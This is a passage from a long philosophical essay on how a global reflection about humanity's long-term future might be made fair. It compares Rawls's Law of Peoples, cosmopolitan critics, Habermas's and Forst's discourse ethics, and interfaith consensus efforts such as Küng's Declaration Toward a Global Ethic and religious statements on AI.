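So the global original position cannot prove to Kazanistan's theologians that they ought to be liberals. But the objection does not show that the parties should represent peoples instead. That set-up also makes assumptions the Christian could reasonably reject, since it lets a delegate her rulers would recognize stand in for her. Tan also points out that Rawls bases human rights on the fundamental interests of individuals, which is already a weak form of cosmopolitanism. Kazanistan has to respect these rights even if its tradition puts the group first. Rawls and his critics therefore both give some individual interests priority over a people's traditions, but they disagree about which ones.

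A global original position might do better with thinner assumptions. If the parties knew only that people need food and safety, and that many people will hold beliefs their rulers reject, they would have good reason to insist on equal freedom of worship and on a right to dissent as individuals, which goes beyond Rawls's list of human rights. They would have less reason to insist on competitive elections everywhere. The result would fall between Rawls's position and Tan's, and a decent people would find it harder to dismiss as a liberal prejudice.

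### A world that peoples share

Rawls's principles of domestic justice apply to a society's *basic structure*, meaning its main political and economic institutions, which affect its members' life prospects from birth. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that there is also a global basic structure. He grants that letting representatives of peoples choose is a plausible way to find rules for relations between states. But he thinks they would choose different rules from Rawls's if they took into account this structure and the fact that the populations of states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense. He calls the Law of Peoples a set of rules for a "vanished Westphalian world", a reference to the 1648 treaties that lawyers associate with a system of separate sovereign states. He thinks this explains why Rawls has no principles for distributing wealth between countries or for handling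 conflicts between groups within one.

The Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria and have no state of their own. If self-determination belongs to peoples, it is unclear why the Turkish government should exercise it for the Kurds who live there. Pogge thinks that being a people is a matter of degree, and that official borders in many places do not follow language, culture or history. Rawls answered that he started with a simple case and hoped to work out principles that would later help with harder ones. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but anyone who convened a global reflection would have to deal with the harder cases from the start.

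Pogge's evidence for a global basic structure is largely about wealth. Whether someone is born Mexican or American matters far more than whether she is born in Kansas or Iowa. Rawls thought the trouble in poor societies commonly lay in their political culture, with oppressive governments and corrupt elites. Pogge agrees about the elites but says foreigners help corrupt them and keep them in power. Governments of rich countries pay for their favourite faction's election campaign or support a coup, and foreign companies bribe officials to accept hazardous waste or to buy useless products at public expense.

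He proposed a tax on extracting natural resources and on pollution, with the proceeds going to the world's poor. It would raise up to 1% of world product, which was about $270 billion a year when he wrote. A $2 charge on each barrel of crude oil would have raised about a sixth of this and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol.

Rawls accepted a duty to assist burdened societies, but only until they can support liberal or decent institutions. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, objects that this treats the present distribution of wealth as fair and asks rich countries only to be generous. Following the political philosopher Brian Barry, he says we cannot know what a country should give away until we know what it is entitled to keep.

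Rawls defends his cut-off with an example of two countries that start equally wealthy. One saves and invests while the other spends, and eventually the first is much richer. A principle with no cut-off would keep taking from the thrifty country to help the spendthrift one. This is a good objection to levelling every difference between countries forever, but it is less effective against a small tax on resource use. Also, a child born in the spendthrift country did not make the choices that left her poor.

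But an argument for redistributing wealth does not by itself show that Kazanistan should not be tolerated. A Rawlsian could accept that there is a global basic structure and conclude that peoples need fairer rules for trade and pollution, but that each may keep its own constitution. Pogge himself expected poor hierarchical societies to welcome his tax and rich democracies to oppose it.

The global basic structure also generally allows whoever controls a country to sell its oil and borrow money in its name. Democracies that buy the oil or lend the money help the government stay in power, so they cannot claim to be simply leaving the country alone. Pogge suggests that other countries need not recognize an authoritarian regime's right to make these deals. This weakens Rawls's case for non-interference, because there may be no neutral way to deal with a non-liberal government. Still, it does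 not follow that a government that consults its people, as Kazanistan's does, has no right to sell oil. That again depends on whether a government can be legitimate without treating each person as an equal citizen.

### Criticism, incentives and force

Some people defend Rawls's toleration because they fear that the alternative is war. Tan replies that judging a government unjust is different from acting on that judgement. A war to protect rights must also be a last resort, have proper authorization and a reasonable chance of success, and not do more harm than it prevents. He accepts that wars for liberal rights, such as the right to vote, would hardly ever meet these conditions, and that they could strengthen conservatives in the country attacked. So he and Rawls would seldom disagree in practice about when to fight.

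Tan and Rawls disagree about peaceful pressure. Tan would encourage governments to criticize non-liberal constitutions at the United Nations, provided they gave reasons and answered the replies in good faith. Other countries could criticize the death penalty in the United States in the same way. He also favours educational exchanges, trade incentives, and making reform a condition of joining some organizations, as the European Union does. He would not expel non-liberal states from the United Nations, because states need somewhere to talk.

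Rawls lets liberals criticize decent peoples freely, so Tan goes too far in sometimes writing as though Rawls leaves no basis for doing so. The dispute is about whether liberal governments and international bodies may use their money and rules to favour liberal reform, which Rawls forbids.

Incentives can also be more or less coercive. Kazanistan can turn down a subsidy, but if the democracies threaten to close a market it depends on, they may cause hardship, much of it to people who have no say in the decision. Tan accepts disincentives only "under appropriate conditions", which he does not specify. A threat to a poor country may leave it as little choice as some uses of force.

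Tan and Rawls have different aims even where their policies coincide. Rawls could be content with a world in which Kazanistan stayed decent and never became liberal. Tan would tolerate Kazanistan for now, but in his view a fully just world would consist of liberal states. This difference matters little for year-to-year diplomacy, but it would matter a great deal if a global reflection were about to make some set of institutions permanent.

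### Persons as participants

In this reconstruction, everyone in Kazanistan would belong to the global reflection as an individual. Their government would not be entitled to speak for them merely because it rules. Tan says that other peoples need not treat an illegitimate state as "the proper voice of its people just because it enjoys de facto authority". If such a government may not sell its people's oil, presumably it may not accept or refuse a division of the galaxies on their behalf. Its diplomats could still attend, since Tan wants liberal states to keep talking to governments they consider illegitimate, but the diplomats would represent only the government.

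Pogge complains that the present world order does not give members of different peoples roughly equal chances to influence the transnational decisions that shape their lives. A reflection that could end in lock-in might be the most important such decision ever made. By his standard, a shepherd in Kazanistan should have about as much chance of affecting it as an engineer in California. The public conversation Ord imagines, which anyone may join, would fall well short of that standard. Even if the shepherd's government let her speak freely, she would need an education, spare time and probably a translator. Pogge wanted his resource tax to pay for similar help, since one of its purposes was to help poor people represent their interests effectively against the rest of humanity.

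The reflection would itself have to be liberal, for the reason Pogge gives about the rules for the whole world. Kazanistan's theologians could argue that the Koran should guide humanity's future, but they could not have the reflection run according to the Koran. If they thought unbelievers should not have an equal voice, they would have lost that argument before the reflection began. Brian Butler objects that when Rawls's account has liberals "tolerate" non-liberal peoples, it marks those peoples as outsiders to a choice that liberals have already made. A cosmopolitan reflection would not treat the theologians as outsiders, but liberals would still have chosen its rules.

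Cosmopolitans could let people choose who speaks for them. A woman content with her monarchy could authorize the king, and her neighbour could authorize an exiled critic or speak for herself, as long as both were free to change their minds. This would accommodate many people who hold non-liberal beliefs, but not a believer who thinks that her clergy's authority comes from God and is not hers to give or withdraw. The reflection would count her as having chosen a representative, which she would deny.

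## Discourse ethics and the right to justification

Rawls and the cosmopolitans both look for fair terms by asking what imaginary parties would choose. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought real people have to find those terms by arguing with each other. Everyone a norm affects must be able to join the argument without first passing a test of decency. Kazanistan's theologians, the Christian who wants to be a judge there and the subjects of an outlaw state would all have the same standing.

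### Habermas's two principles

Habermas called this theory *discourse ethics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he counts speech as "discourse" only if the speakers are trying to reach a consensus based on reasons. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, states two principles:

- The discourse principle, (D): a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse.
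- The universalization principle, (U): a norm is valid when all concerned could jointly and freely accept what its general observance would foreseeably do to each person's interests and values.

Suppose the villages around a lake are considering a ban on fishing in spring. Under (U), they would have to consider both a family that needs the food and a family that makes a religious offering of the first catch. Habermas included values so that the discussion would not push aside any group's view of the world. In return, participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. Acceptance also requires that they be convinced. A family that agrees to the ban because its neighbours threaten to stop buying its timber has struck a bargain rather than accepted the ban in Habermas's sense.

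In his later work, Habermas separates moral questions from ethical ones. Moral questions are about what is equally in everyone's interest. Ethical questions are about what a good life is "for me" or "for us", and people answer them within communities that share values. In his view, only moral norms need everyone's agreement, and they take priority over ethical values. Seyla Benhabib, Hilary Putnam and others have argued that he cannot separate the two kinds of question, because people's values affect what they count as their interests.

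### What arguing presupposes

Habermas holds that anyone who argues in earnest already relies on certain rules. He borrows a sample of them from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion.
3. Anyone may introduce any assertion.
4. Anyone may express their attitudes, desires and needs.
5. No coercion may stop a speaker from using these rights.

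The argument for them goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who argues is trying to convince others that a claim is right.
2. Threats can make people say yes, and silencing the critics can make a room unanimous, but neither shows that the claim is right.
3. So anyone who argues has to suppose that objectors are free to speak and that only reasons will decide the matter.
4. Someone who argues against these rules therefore relies on what he denies.

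Habermas calls this a performative contradiction. A minister who announced that he had convinced everyone by locking up his critics would commit one.

These steps establish at most some rules for arguing, which do not by themselves tell people how to live. Habermas first hoped to derive (U) logically from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of his critics, and at most one of his followers, thinks the derivation works. Habermas later presented (U) as a hypothesis that explains how people justify norms.

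Kazanistan illustrates the gap. A religious scholar there can debate a point of law with his colleagues, answer all their objections and threaten nobody, with no women in the room. He would contradict himself if he claimed to have convinced the women, but he may think they have nothing relevant to add. Habermas says that deliberation excludes nobody who can make "relevant contributions", so who is included depends on who decides what is relevant. If the law concerns women's lives, the scholar can hardly know that they have nothing to add without asking them. This is a good reason to hear them, but it does not show that the law needs their agreement.

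### Forst's two criteria

Rainer Forst, a former student of Habermas, tries to close this gap with a moral premise. In *The Right to Justification*, Forst (2012) argues that everyone has a right not to live under laws or institutions that nobody can adequately justify to them. He sees the victim of injustice primarily as the person who "does not 'count'" when others decide who produces and receives what, rather than someone who lacks certain goods. The first good that justice must secure is therefore the effective power to demand and challenge reasons.

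Besch reconstructs the argument in three steps. When we claim that a moral or political view is correct, we commit ourselves to defending it with reasons that meet the criteria of reciprocity and generality. By keeping to these criteria, we grant everyone affected a right to justification. Other human rights can then follow, as claims that nobody could refuse with reasons that meet these criteria.

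Reciprocity means that people may not claim a right or privilege that they deny to others, or assume that others share their own interests, values or beliefs. Generality means that the reasons for a norm must be open to everyone it affects, so that two powerful groups cannot settle a matter at the expense of a third. Reasons for rejecting a norm must also meet these criteria, so a person cannot block a tax merely because she would rather not pay it.

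### A rule that binds women

Suppose Kazanistan's all-male council of religious scholars offers four reasons for a law that requires a woman to get her husband's or father's permission before she takes a job.

The first is that God commands it. This fails the second part of reciprocity, because some of the women are Christians and some are Muslims who read the same scripture differently. The scholars would not accept a law that rested on another faith's scripture or on a rival school's reading of their own.

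The scholars then say that the law is fair because men have duties too, such as supporting their families. Reciprocity allows people to have different duties, but no man needs his wife's permission to work, and only men sit on the council that could change either set of duties. So the scholars are claiming a power over women's lives that they would not let women have over theirs.

Their third reason is that employers exploit women. This reason does not depend on anyone's religion, so it deserves an answer. Generality requires the council to hear that answer from the women who work or want to work, and they may reply that factory inspectors would protect them better. They may also ask why young men in dangerous jobs do not need permission from their mothers.

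Finally, the scholars say that most women in Kazanistan support the law. Even if this is true and the women were free to say otherwise, the law still fails generality, because it also binds the women who reject it. Women who support the law could go on asking their husbands for permission without it.

Now suppose a woman who opposes the law wants the state to stop the scholars from teaching that wives should ask permission. Her demand also fails, because she wants to live by her own convictions while denying the scholars the freedom to teach theirs. The scholars may therefore preach the rule but not enforce it. Habermas makes a similar distinction in *Religious Tolerance*, where freedom of association prevents religious authorities from compelling their members' consciences.

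The scholars could object that the criteria treat God's command as a private opinion, when they believe it is the most important fact about the case. Forst can answer that the women who disagree also believe they have the facts right, and that the law has to be justifiable to them too. But this answer assumes that each woman is an equal whom the scholars have to convince, and the scholars deny that.

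### Benhabib on dialogue between cultures

The Turkish-American philosopher Benhabib uses discourse ethics to ask how cultural groups can share institutions. In *Who are "We"?*, a chapter of *The Claims of Culture*, Benhabib (2002) argues that a community of discourse can arise wherever people can affect each other's actions, well-being or identity, even across state borders. She also rejects the idea that cultures are or should be pure, so she would not expect one delegate to speak for "Islam" and another for "the West".

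She allows a good deal of room for difference. In *The Claims of Culture*, she accepts some kinds of legal pluralism, in which groups run part of their own law, as well as power-sharing between groups, provided they meet three conditions:

- *Egalitarian reciprocity*: members of minorities must not have fewer civil, political, economic or cultural rights than the majority.
- *Voluntary self-ascription*: the state must not assign people to a group merely because they were born into it. At some point in their adult lives, it should preferably ask them whether they accept their membership.
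- *Freedom of exit and association*: people must be free to leave. Leaving may cost them friends, land rights or benefits, but the state may regulate the formal costs.

These conditions limit what a group may do to its members, and nobody has to meet them before entering the dialogue. A Muslim community could run its own family court if its women kept equal rights and could take their cases elsewhere.

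The second condition is the hardest for followers of some traditions to accept. In Orthodox Jewish law, for example, someone born to a Jewish mother is Jewish whatever she later says. An official who asked her whether she accepted her membership would be treating it as a choice. Her community could ignore her answer for religious purposes, but it would have to respect her answer if it wanted legal power over her.

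### Translating religious reasons

Rawls allowed citizens to bring religious arguments into political debate as long as they added sufficient non-religious ones in due course. In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, Habermas thinks this requirement is too demanding for devout citizens. Many know of no secular argument for what they believe, and some consider it a religious duty to decide questions of justice on religious grounds.

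He therefore puts the requirement on institutions. Citizens may argue in religious terms in newspapers, in meetings and on the street, but only secular reasons count in parliaments, courts and ministries. He would even let the president of a parliament strike religious justifications from the minutes. Someone has to translate religious arguments into secular terms before they reach these institutions. As an example, he cites German Christians who turned the statement that God created man in his own image into a claim that an embryo fertilized outside the womb has human rights.

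Secular citizens have to help with the translation and take seriously the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth. Believers have to find their own religious grounds for accepting other faiths, the authority of science and the priority of secular reasons in politics. They can still believe that only their own religion is true.

Finlayson, in *Rawls and Habermas on religion and public reason*, reports that virtually all commentators see no essential difference between this proposal and Rawls's. There is some difference for an ordinary churchgoer, who can say what she thinks and leave the translation to others, but a devout member of parliament still cannot use her religious reasons in that role. *On Translating Religious Reasons* (2016) argues against translation into an allegedly neutral vocabulary, on the ground that both Rawls and Habermas mischaracterize how religious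 reasons differ from secular ones. Walhof, in *Habermas, same-sex marriage and the problem of religion in public life*, adds that Habermas treats religion as essentially apolitical in origin.

The German example shows that translation can remove the reason people believe a claim. The secular version leaves out God, so a secular majority that rejects the claim about embryos has not considered the argument Christians find convincing. Habermas also designed the rule mainly for Western countries with established secular democracies. In a global reflection, religious people might well be the majority, and they could ask why they have to do the translating.

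### How this differs from Rawls and the cosmopolitans

Rawls has Kazanistan's government consult its religious minorities and then decide for them. Discourse ethics instead requires members of those minorities to take part themselves, and it treats a norm they could not accept as invalid. Habermas also objected to Rawls's method because he thought that a philosopher who designs a society's basic norms "on the drafting table" is doing a job that belongs to its citizens.

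The contrast with Rawls's thought experiment is less sharp in practice. Since nobody can hold a discussion with everyone a norm affects, Habermas lets participants imagine themselves in the place of absent people, including those not yet born. The Stanford entry points out that two people could then speak for all of humanity, which would hardly be better than one person thinking alone. But a living shepherd can correct people who misrepresent her if someone asks her, and the theory's advantage over Rawls's depends on how often people like her are asked.

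Pogge and Tan start from a full set of liberal rights, whereas discourse ethics starts from a procedure in which people work out the list of rights by arguing. A Kazanistani could therefore propose a right that no liberal had thought of, or dispute how liberals interpret an existing one. Some rights must still be in place from the start, because people cannot argue freely if the police may arrest them for it. The two views also agree on some points, since Benhabib defends a Kantian cosmopolitanism in *Cosmopolitanism Reconsidered*.

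### Whether the rules of argument are liberal

In many communities, a person's age, sex or learning determines whom they may contradict, so a rule that anyone may question anything looks like a restatement of the liberal right to free speech. Amy Allen goes further and accuses Habermas of treating European modernity as the most advanced stage of a learning process.

Flynn (2003), in *Habermas on human rights*, replies that Habermas bases rights on relations between people who share a community of law. This reduces the tension with non-Western cultures that put the community first. It is a fair answer to critics who associate rights with isolated, self-interested individuals, but it does not address the complaint about hierarchy, because a close-knit community can still be unequal.

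Forst replies that people everywhere protest, in their own moral language, against rule that nobody has justified to them. Chinese rebels, for instance, claimed that a bad emperor had lost the mandate of Heaven. This is good evidence that liberals are not the only people who demand reasons. It is much weaker evidence that people everywhere consider everyone equally entitled to reasons, since a rebel could demand them from the emperor without thinking that he owed any to his wife.

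So the objection is partly right. Benhabib openly adds two moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity, and Forst says that his theory does not rest on a "neutral" foundation. These positions are easier to defend than the claim that everyone who argues has already accepted equality. But they leave Benhabib and Forst unable to show that their opponents contradict themselves, so they have to persuade those opponents that the women they rule deserve an answer.

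### Refusal and revelation

Habermas assumes that participants want to settle their conflicts through communication rather than violence or even compromise. Some people would prefer a compromise, and others would rather not talk at all.

Under the right to justification, what follows from a refusal to discuss norms depends on who refuses. If the Old Order Amish stay away and impose nothing on outsiders, they owe outsiders no reasons for how they live, though they still owe reasons to their children. A king who refuses to explain his laws violates his subjects' right, whether or not he contradicts himself. If others want to impose a norm on people who will not discuss it, they cannot count silence as acceptance.

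Reasoning from revelation is a harder case. Discourse ethics allows Kazanistan's theologians to say that the Koran settles a question, but others may challenge that claim, and the theologians cannot make the Koran binding on unbelievers. A theologian could reply that a commandment that needs unbelievers' agreement is not a commandment. Discourse ethics has no argument that would persuade him on his own premises. Habermas admits that a liberal state has no proper means of making citizens adopt the attitudes he hopes for, and that philosophers cannot decide from outside whether a "modernized" faith is still the real one.

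### A reflection open to everyone

Habermas wrote about world institutions but not about a global reflection, so applying his theory to one takes some reconstruction. He wanted a reformed United Nations whose General Assembly would represent both states and individual citizens. The UN would deal only with peace and grave violations of human rights, while regional blocs, liberal and illiberal, negotiated over wealth, migration and the environment. Much of what Ord wants humanity to reflect on would fall outside the UN's remit. A worldwide discussion could still consider what the best future is, but this would be an ethical question in Habermas's sense, which communities may answer differently, since universal agreement is needed only for norms that bind everyone.

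Decisions about space would probably have to be justified to everyone, because they affect everyone. MacAskill's idea of giving each living person a thousand galaxies would not satisfy Forst, however generous the share. Forst criticizes theories that treat justice as a matter of correctly programming "a giant distribution machine", because they reduce people to recipients of a decision they should have helped to make.

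Nobody would have to qualify for the discussion, which would include the populations of burdened societies, benevolent absolutisms and outlaw states, as well as the Amish children whom the court in *Yoder* did not hear. Billions of people could not hold one conversation, even with software such as the AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers named after Habermas. Most would therefore need representatives, who would have to report back to them and accept correction.

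The reflection could reach a consensus and still fail. It would fail if some people agreed only because they feared their government or needed another country's money, or if a religious objection disappeared in translation and nobody went back to ask the believers. A truce between the great powers would also fail as a moral agreement, though it might be much better than war.

Lock-in raises a further problem, even if everyone agrees to it. Habermas holds that anyone who claims something is true is obliged to defend it against all future objections, and he treats moral rightness as analogous to truth. People can still object to a locked-in norm, but they can no longer change it if an objection proves sound. The theory therefore favours decisions that later generations can reopen. It gives less guidance when every option is irreversible, because postponing a decision can also bind people who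 never agreed to wait.

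## Agreement reached from within religious and cultural traditions

A theologian who thinks God's commands need nobody's agreement may still find reasons in his own scripture to protect people who disagree with him. Some philosophers and religious leaders therefore look for shared values inside each tradition instead of deriving them from the liberal premise that people are free and equal. They want an overlapping consensus that believers like him could join.

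### The UNESCO inquiry of 1947

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked scholars and public figures what they thought human rights rested on. Gandhi replied that he had learned from his mother that all rights come from duty well done. The Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights as such but had long recognized a right to revolt against oppressive rulers.

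Jacques Maritain, the French Catholic philosopher who introduced the published replies, recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They said they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

The inquiry is weak evidence of worldwide agreement. Mark Goodale, an anthropologist who republished the replies in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that most came from Western Europe and North America. The UN commission also made little use of them.

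### Taylor's unforced consensus

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took up Maritain's idea in his essay *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He separates three things that Western lawyers tend to treat as one:

- a norm of conduct, such as the rule that nobody may torture a prisoner
- a legal form, such as an individual right that the prisoner can claim in court
- a justification, such as the belief that autonomy gives each person dignity

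People can agree on a norm while disagreeing about why it is right. Taylor's main example is Thailand, where reforming Buddhists support democracy and human rights because they are committed to non-violence and believe that each person must seek enlightenment for herself. These reformers show that Buddhism can supply grounds for human rights, but they are a minority, and most Thai Buddhists may never have looked for such grounds in their religion.

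Taylor thinks people will eventually have to ask why others accept the norms they share. Two countries that both forbid cruel punishment may disagree about flogging, and neither will understand the other's position without knowing why the other accepted the rule. He expects people to agree on norms first and then learn what those norms mean to each other, because without that understanding mutual suspicion would wreck the agreement. He considers equality between the sexes a harder case, since changing gender roles can threaten people's sense of who they are.

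Taylor did not write about a global reflection, but in a reconstruction of his view, the delegates would settle some norms early and leave the question of what is ultimately valuable until later, if they ever reached it. Ord wants that question answered before humanity does anything irreversible.

### An-Na'im's reading of the Koran

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, has tried to do this work inside Islam. In *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), he adopts a method from his teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha:

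1. Some verses of the Koran date from Muhammad's early years in Mecca, and others from his later years in Medina, where he governed a community.
2. The Meccan verses generally address all humanity and rely on persuasion. Some Medinan verses permit war against unbelievers or give men authority over women.
3. Where verses conflicted, classical jurists usually based the law on the later ones.
4. Taha argued that the later verses suited the seventh century, while the earlier ones carry Islam's permanent message. Modern Muslims should therefore base their law on the earlier verses.

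An-Na'im concludes that Islamic law can give women and non-Muslims full equality and let Muslims leave the faith. A believer can accept his argument without ranking human rights above the Koran. A conservative could object that An-Na'im chose his conclusion before consulting the text. This is partly fair, but the classical jurists also had to choose a rule for conflicting verses, and they chose one that suited the empires they served.

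So far few Muslim scholars have accepted the method, and Sudan's government hanged Taha for apostasy in 1985. In a 1992 essay, An-Na'im himself doubted that reinterpretation would ever abolish amputation for theft, because the Koran explicitly prescribes it. He thought jurists could, however, make the conditions for the penalty so strict that courts would hardly ever impose it.

### One text for all religions

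The best-known attempt to write down what religions share came from the Parliament of the World's Religions, which first met in Chicago in 1893. The Global Ethic Foundation's *Global Ethic Standards* traces the project to 1989, when the Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng gave a lecture in Chicago and urged the organizers of a centenary meeting to proclaim an ethical consensus. The Berkley Center's *The Global Ethic* adds that Küng had not planned to write the text himself, but the parliament's executive director persuaded him to. He sent drafts to colleagues of many faiths, and the parliament's leaders collected comments from over a hundred religious leaders and scholars.

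Leonard Swidler, an American scholar who had campaigned for the project with Küng, wrote a rival draft. According to the Dialogue Institute's *Related Documents*, he meant it as a template that communities could use to write their own ethic, whereas Küng wrote a text for people to sign. Swidler's plan was closer to Taylor's idea, since each community would have started from its own concerns, but it would have produced many separate documents instead of a common one.

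The parliament chose Küng's text. Twenty of its presidents signed it before the main assembly met, and officials said that the 200 or more other leaders could sign it but not change it, according to the Associated Press' *World's religious leaders declare global ethic for humankind* (1993). Hinduism Today's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) reports that many of those leaders objected because they wanted to help create the document and "not merely sign their names to it". Others wanted it to be "less Western", the parliament's chairman told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting of World Religions Leads to Ethics Rules*. The organizers responded by calling the document an "initial" declaration.

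### Who signed

A later reprint, Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic*, gives the number of signatories as 143. They included the Dalai Lama, Cardinal Joseph Bernardin of Chicago, Sikhs, Jains, Taoists and neo-pagans. All signed as individuals, so they did not commit their religions to anything.

Some groups stayed out because of who else was taking part. The Greek Orthodox diocese of Chicago withdrew from the parliament. In a letter quoted in the Pluralism Project's *Parliament of Religions, 1993 and Beyond*, it explained that it could not associate with groups that profess no belief in God. Some Buddhists protested that other leaders kept describing all religions as religions of God. The Jewish groups present did not sign at the closing ceremony because the Black Muslim leader Louis Farrakhan had spoken, but they told the Los Angeles Times that they did not object to the text. Küng's reprint lists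 Judaism among the signatories' faiths, so presumably some Jewish leaders signed before or after the ceremony.

The parliament's 25 presidents, listed with their offices in JainQQ's *Presidents of the 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions*, only partly fit critics' frequent complaint that senior male clergy speak for everyone else in interfaith projects. Seven appear to be women, and the men include a diplomat and a member of India's parliament. Geography is a bigger problem, since twelve of the presidents lived in the United States and seven in India. One came from Africa, one from the Middle East, and none from China or Latin America. McCann, in *Toward a Global Ethic*, defends the declaration's continuing relevance but acknowledges that it was odd for a Swiss theologian to write it for a meeting in Chicago.

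### What the declaration contains

Küng started from the principles that everyone must treat every human being humanely and that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. From these he derived the four "irrevocable directives" in the Parliament of the World's Religions' original *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* (1993). The parliament's trustees approved a fifth directive in July 2018, after months of consultation in which Küng took part.

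| Commitment | Ancient command | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violence and respect for life | Do not kill | No state or religion may persecute or expel a minority |
| Solidarity and a just economic order | Do not steal | Owners must consider the needs of society |
| Tolerance and truthfulness | Do not lie | Clergy must not incite hatred of other faiths |
| Equal rights and partnership between men and women | Do not commit sexual immorality | People must resist male domination, even when others preach it as religion |
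| Sustainability and care for the Earth (2018) | Do not be greedy | People should limit consumption to what ecosystems can bear |

Küng left out the word "God", which would have excluded many Buddhists. He also left out abortion, euthanasia, contraception, homosexuality and the ordination of women, and told the Associated Press that including such divisive issues would have doomed the effort. The signers acknowledged that consensus on disputed questions in sexual, medical and political ethics would be hard to reach.

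Critics call the wording of Hans Küng's Declaration Toward a Global Ethic too abstract. The Berkley Center replies that Küng kept it general so that each religion could restate it in its own terms. General wording works for a rule against lying, but everyone can agree to a ban on "sexual immorality" only because each signer can decide what counts as immoral.

Other passages are demanding. One states that nobody should be treated as a "second-class citizen", and it is hard to see how the rulers of Kazanistan, who reserve high office for Muslims, could sign that in good faith. Cardinal Bernardin endorsed equal partnership between men and women, although his church ordains only men. He may have thought the two compatible, or he may have found the text easy to sign because it did not bind his church.

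One passage that bears directly on a global reflection condemns the "militarization of the cosmos" and rejects human dominance over nature and the cosmos. Someone who thinks humanity should leave other galaxies alone could cite it, but someone who wants to settle them could reply that cultivating a lifeless planet does not dominate anyone.

Non-believers, who make up roughly a quarter of humanity by the Pew Research Center's estimate, had little part in any of this. Küng addressed the declaration to all people, "whether religious or not". In an essay on the Human Dignity and Humiliation Studies website, he wrote that believers and non-believers can each defend human dignity in their own way. But the signers speak as people who base their lives on an "Ultimate Reality", so they are inviting atheists to agree with conclusions that atheists did not help reach.

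### The pope and the grand imam

In February 2019, Pope Francis and Ahmed el-Tayeb, the grand imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, signed the *Document on Human Fraternity* in Abu Dhabi. They rejected both violence in God's name and forcing people to adhere to a religion, and called for equal citizenship and for women's rights to education, work and political participation. They had only two traditions to satisfy, so they could be more specific than Küng, and they condemned abortion and euthanasia, two subjects he had avoided.

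The complaint about senior male clergy applies much more to this document, which two men signed. It also treats non-believers less favorably than the Chicago document did. The signers address people who have faith in God, and they list atheistic and agnostic extremism alongside religious extremism as products of despair. They do not mention the laws against leaving Islam that some Muslim-majority countries enforce.

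Even the agreed wording was ambiguous. The signers wrote that God wills the diversity of religions, which alarmed some conservative Catholics. Bishop Athanasius Schneider later reported that Francis had told him the sentence meant only that God permits this diversity, but a Muslim reader may well have taken it to mean more.

### Faith leaders on artificial intelligence

The Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) began as an agreement with Microsoft, IBM and others on six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and representatives of eleven religions gathered in Hiroshima to support it in 2024. A secular engineer could accept all six, which makes the call easy to join but makes it hard to see what any religion contributed. None of the principles concerns who should choose humanity's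 long-term aims.

In 2026, religious leaders spoke about AI more often, though not always together. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The World Council of Churches signed a civil-society statement calling for a halt to the use of AI in military "kill chains" (Ecumenical News, *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*). *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes religious groups renewing their calls for nuclear disarmament because of AI. Swiss Catholic and Protestant leaders issued joint guidelines on AI in October and told The Pillar that they had drafted them partly with AI tools (*Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders' AI guidelines*).

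The ABP Live opinion piece *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to Taylor's model. It welcomes the pope's appeal from a Hindu standpoint, grounding it in the Gayatri Mantra, a prayer for the guidance of the intellect. It proposes a lasting interfaith alliance on AI that would not seek theological uniformity.

PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that technology executives have begun seeking advice from religious leaders of various faiths, though some experts think the matter is less simple. The companies choose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, so these consultations fall far short of an agreement among traditions.

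### Agreement on means

Even sincere agreement might not survive the changes that advanced AI could bring. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider the hopeful thought that people already share most of their values, since nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy. They reject it, for roughly these reasons:

1. Health, wealth and autonomy help people achieve almost any goal.
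2. People with very different goals therefore all want more of them.
3. Advanced technology could supply these goods in abundance and let people pursue very specific ends.
4. People's ends differ, so much of the agreement will probably break down.

Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences would both build a hospital today. With enough technology, the first might want to turn people into minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the second might consider a disaster. Similarly, a Buddhist might want to free minds from all craving, while a Christian might want them to keep longing for God.

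Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done little moral reflection so far, and that views which are close now could grow far apart with much more reflection.

They also think social pressure explains some of today's agreement. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This looks like the kind of internal reinterpretation An-Na'im hopes for, but it was largely forced. After a few generations, even believers may be unable to tell whether their predecessors changed their minds or gave in.

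The argument about means is stronger against shared lists of goods than against shared rules of conduct. Most people who oppose torture do not oppose it for the sake of some further goal, so technology gives them no reason to stop. Küng's directives are largely rules of this kind. But new technology also creates cases that the old rules do not settle, and then people's reasons for the rules matter. Suppose engineers copied a human mind into a computer. Someone who forbids killing because humans have souls might see nothing wrong with deleting the copy, while someone who forbids killing because it ends a life of experiences might call the deletion murder.

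Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade and compromise between people whose views have only partly converged, and they do not conclude that the future must go badly.

### Human rights as a standard for AI

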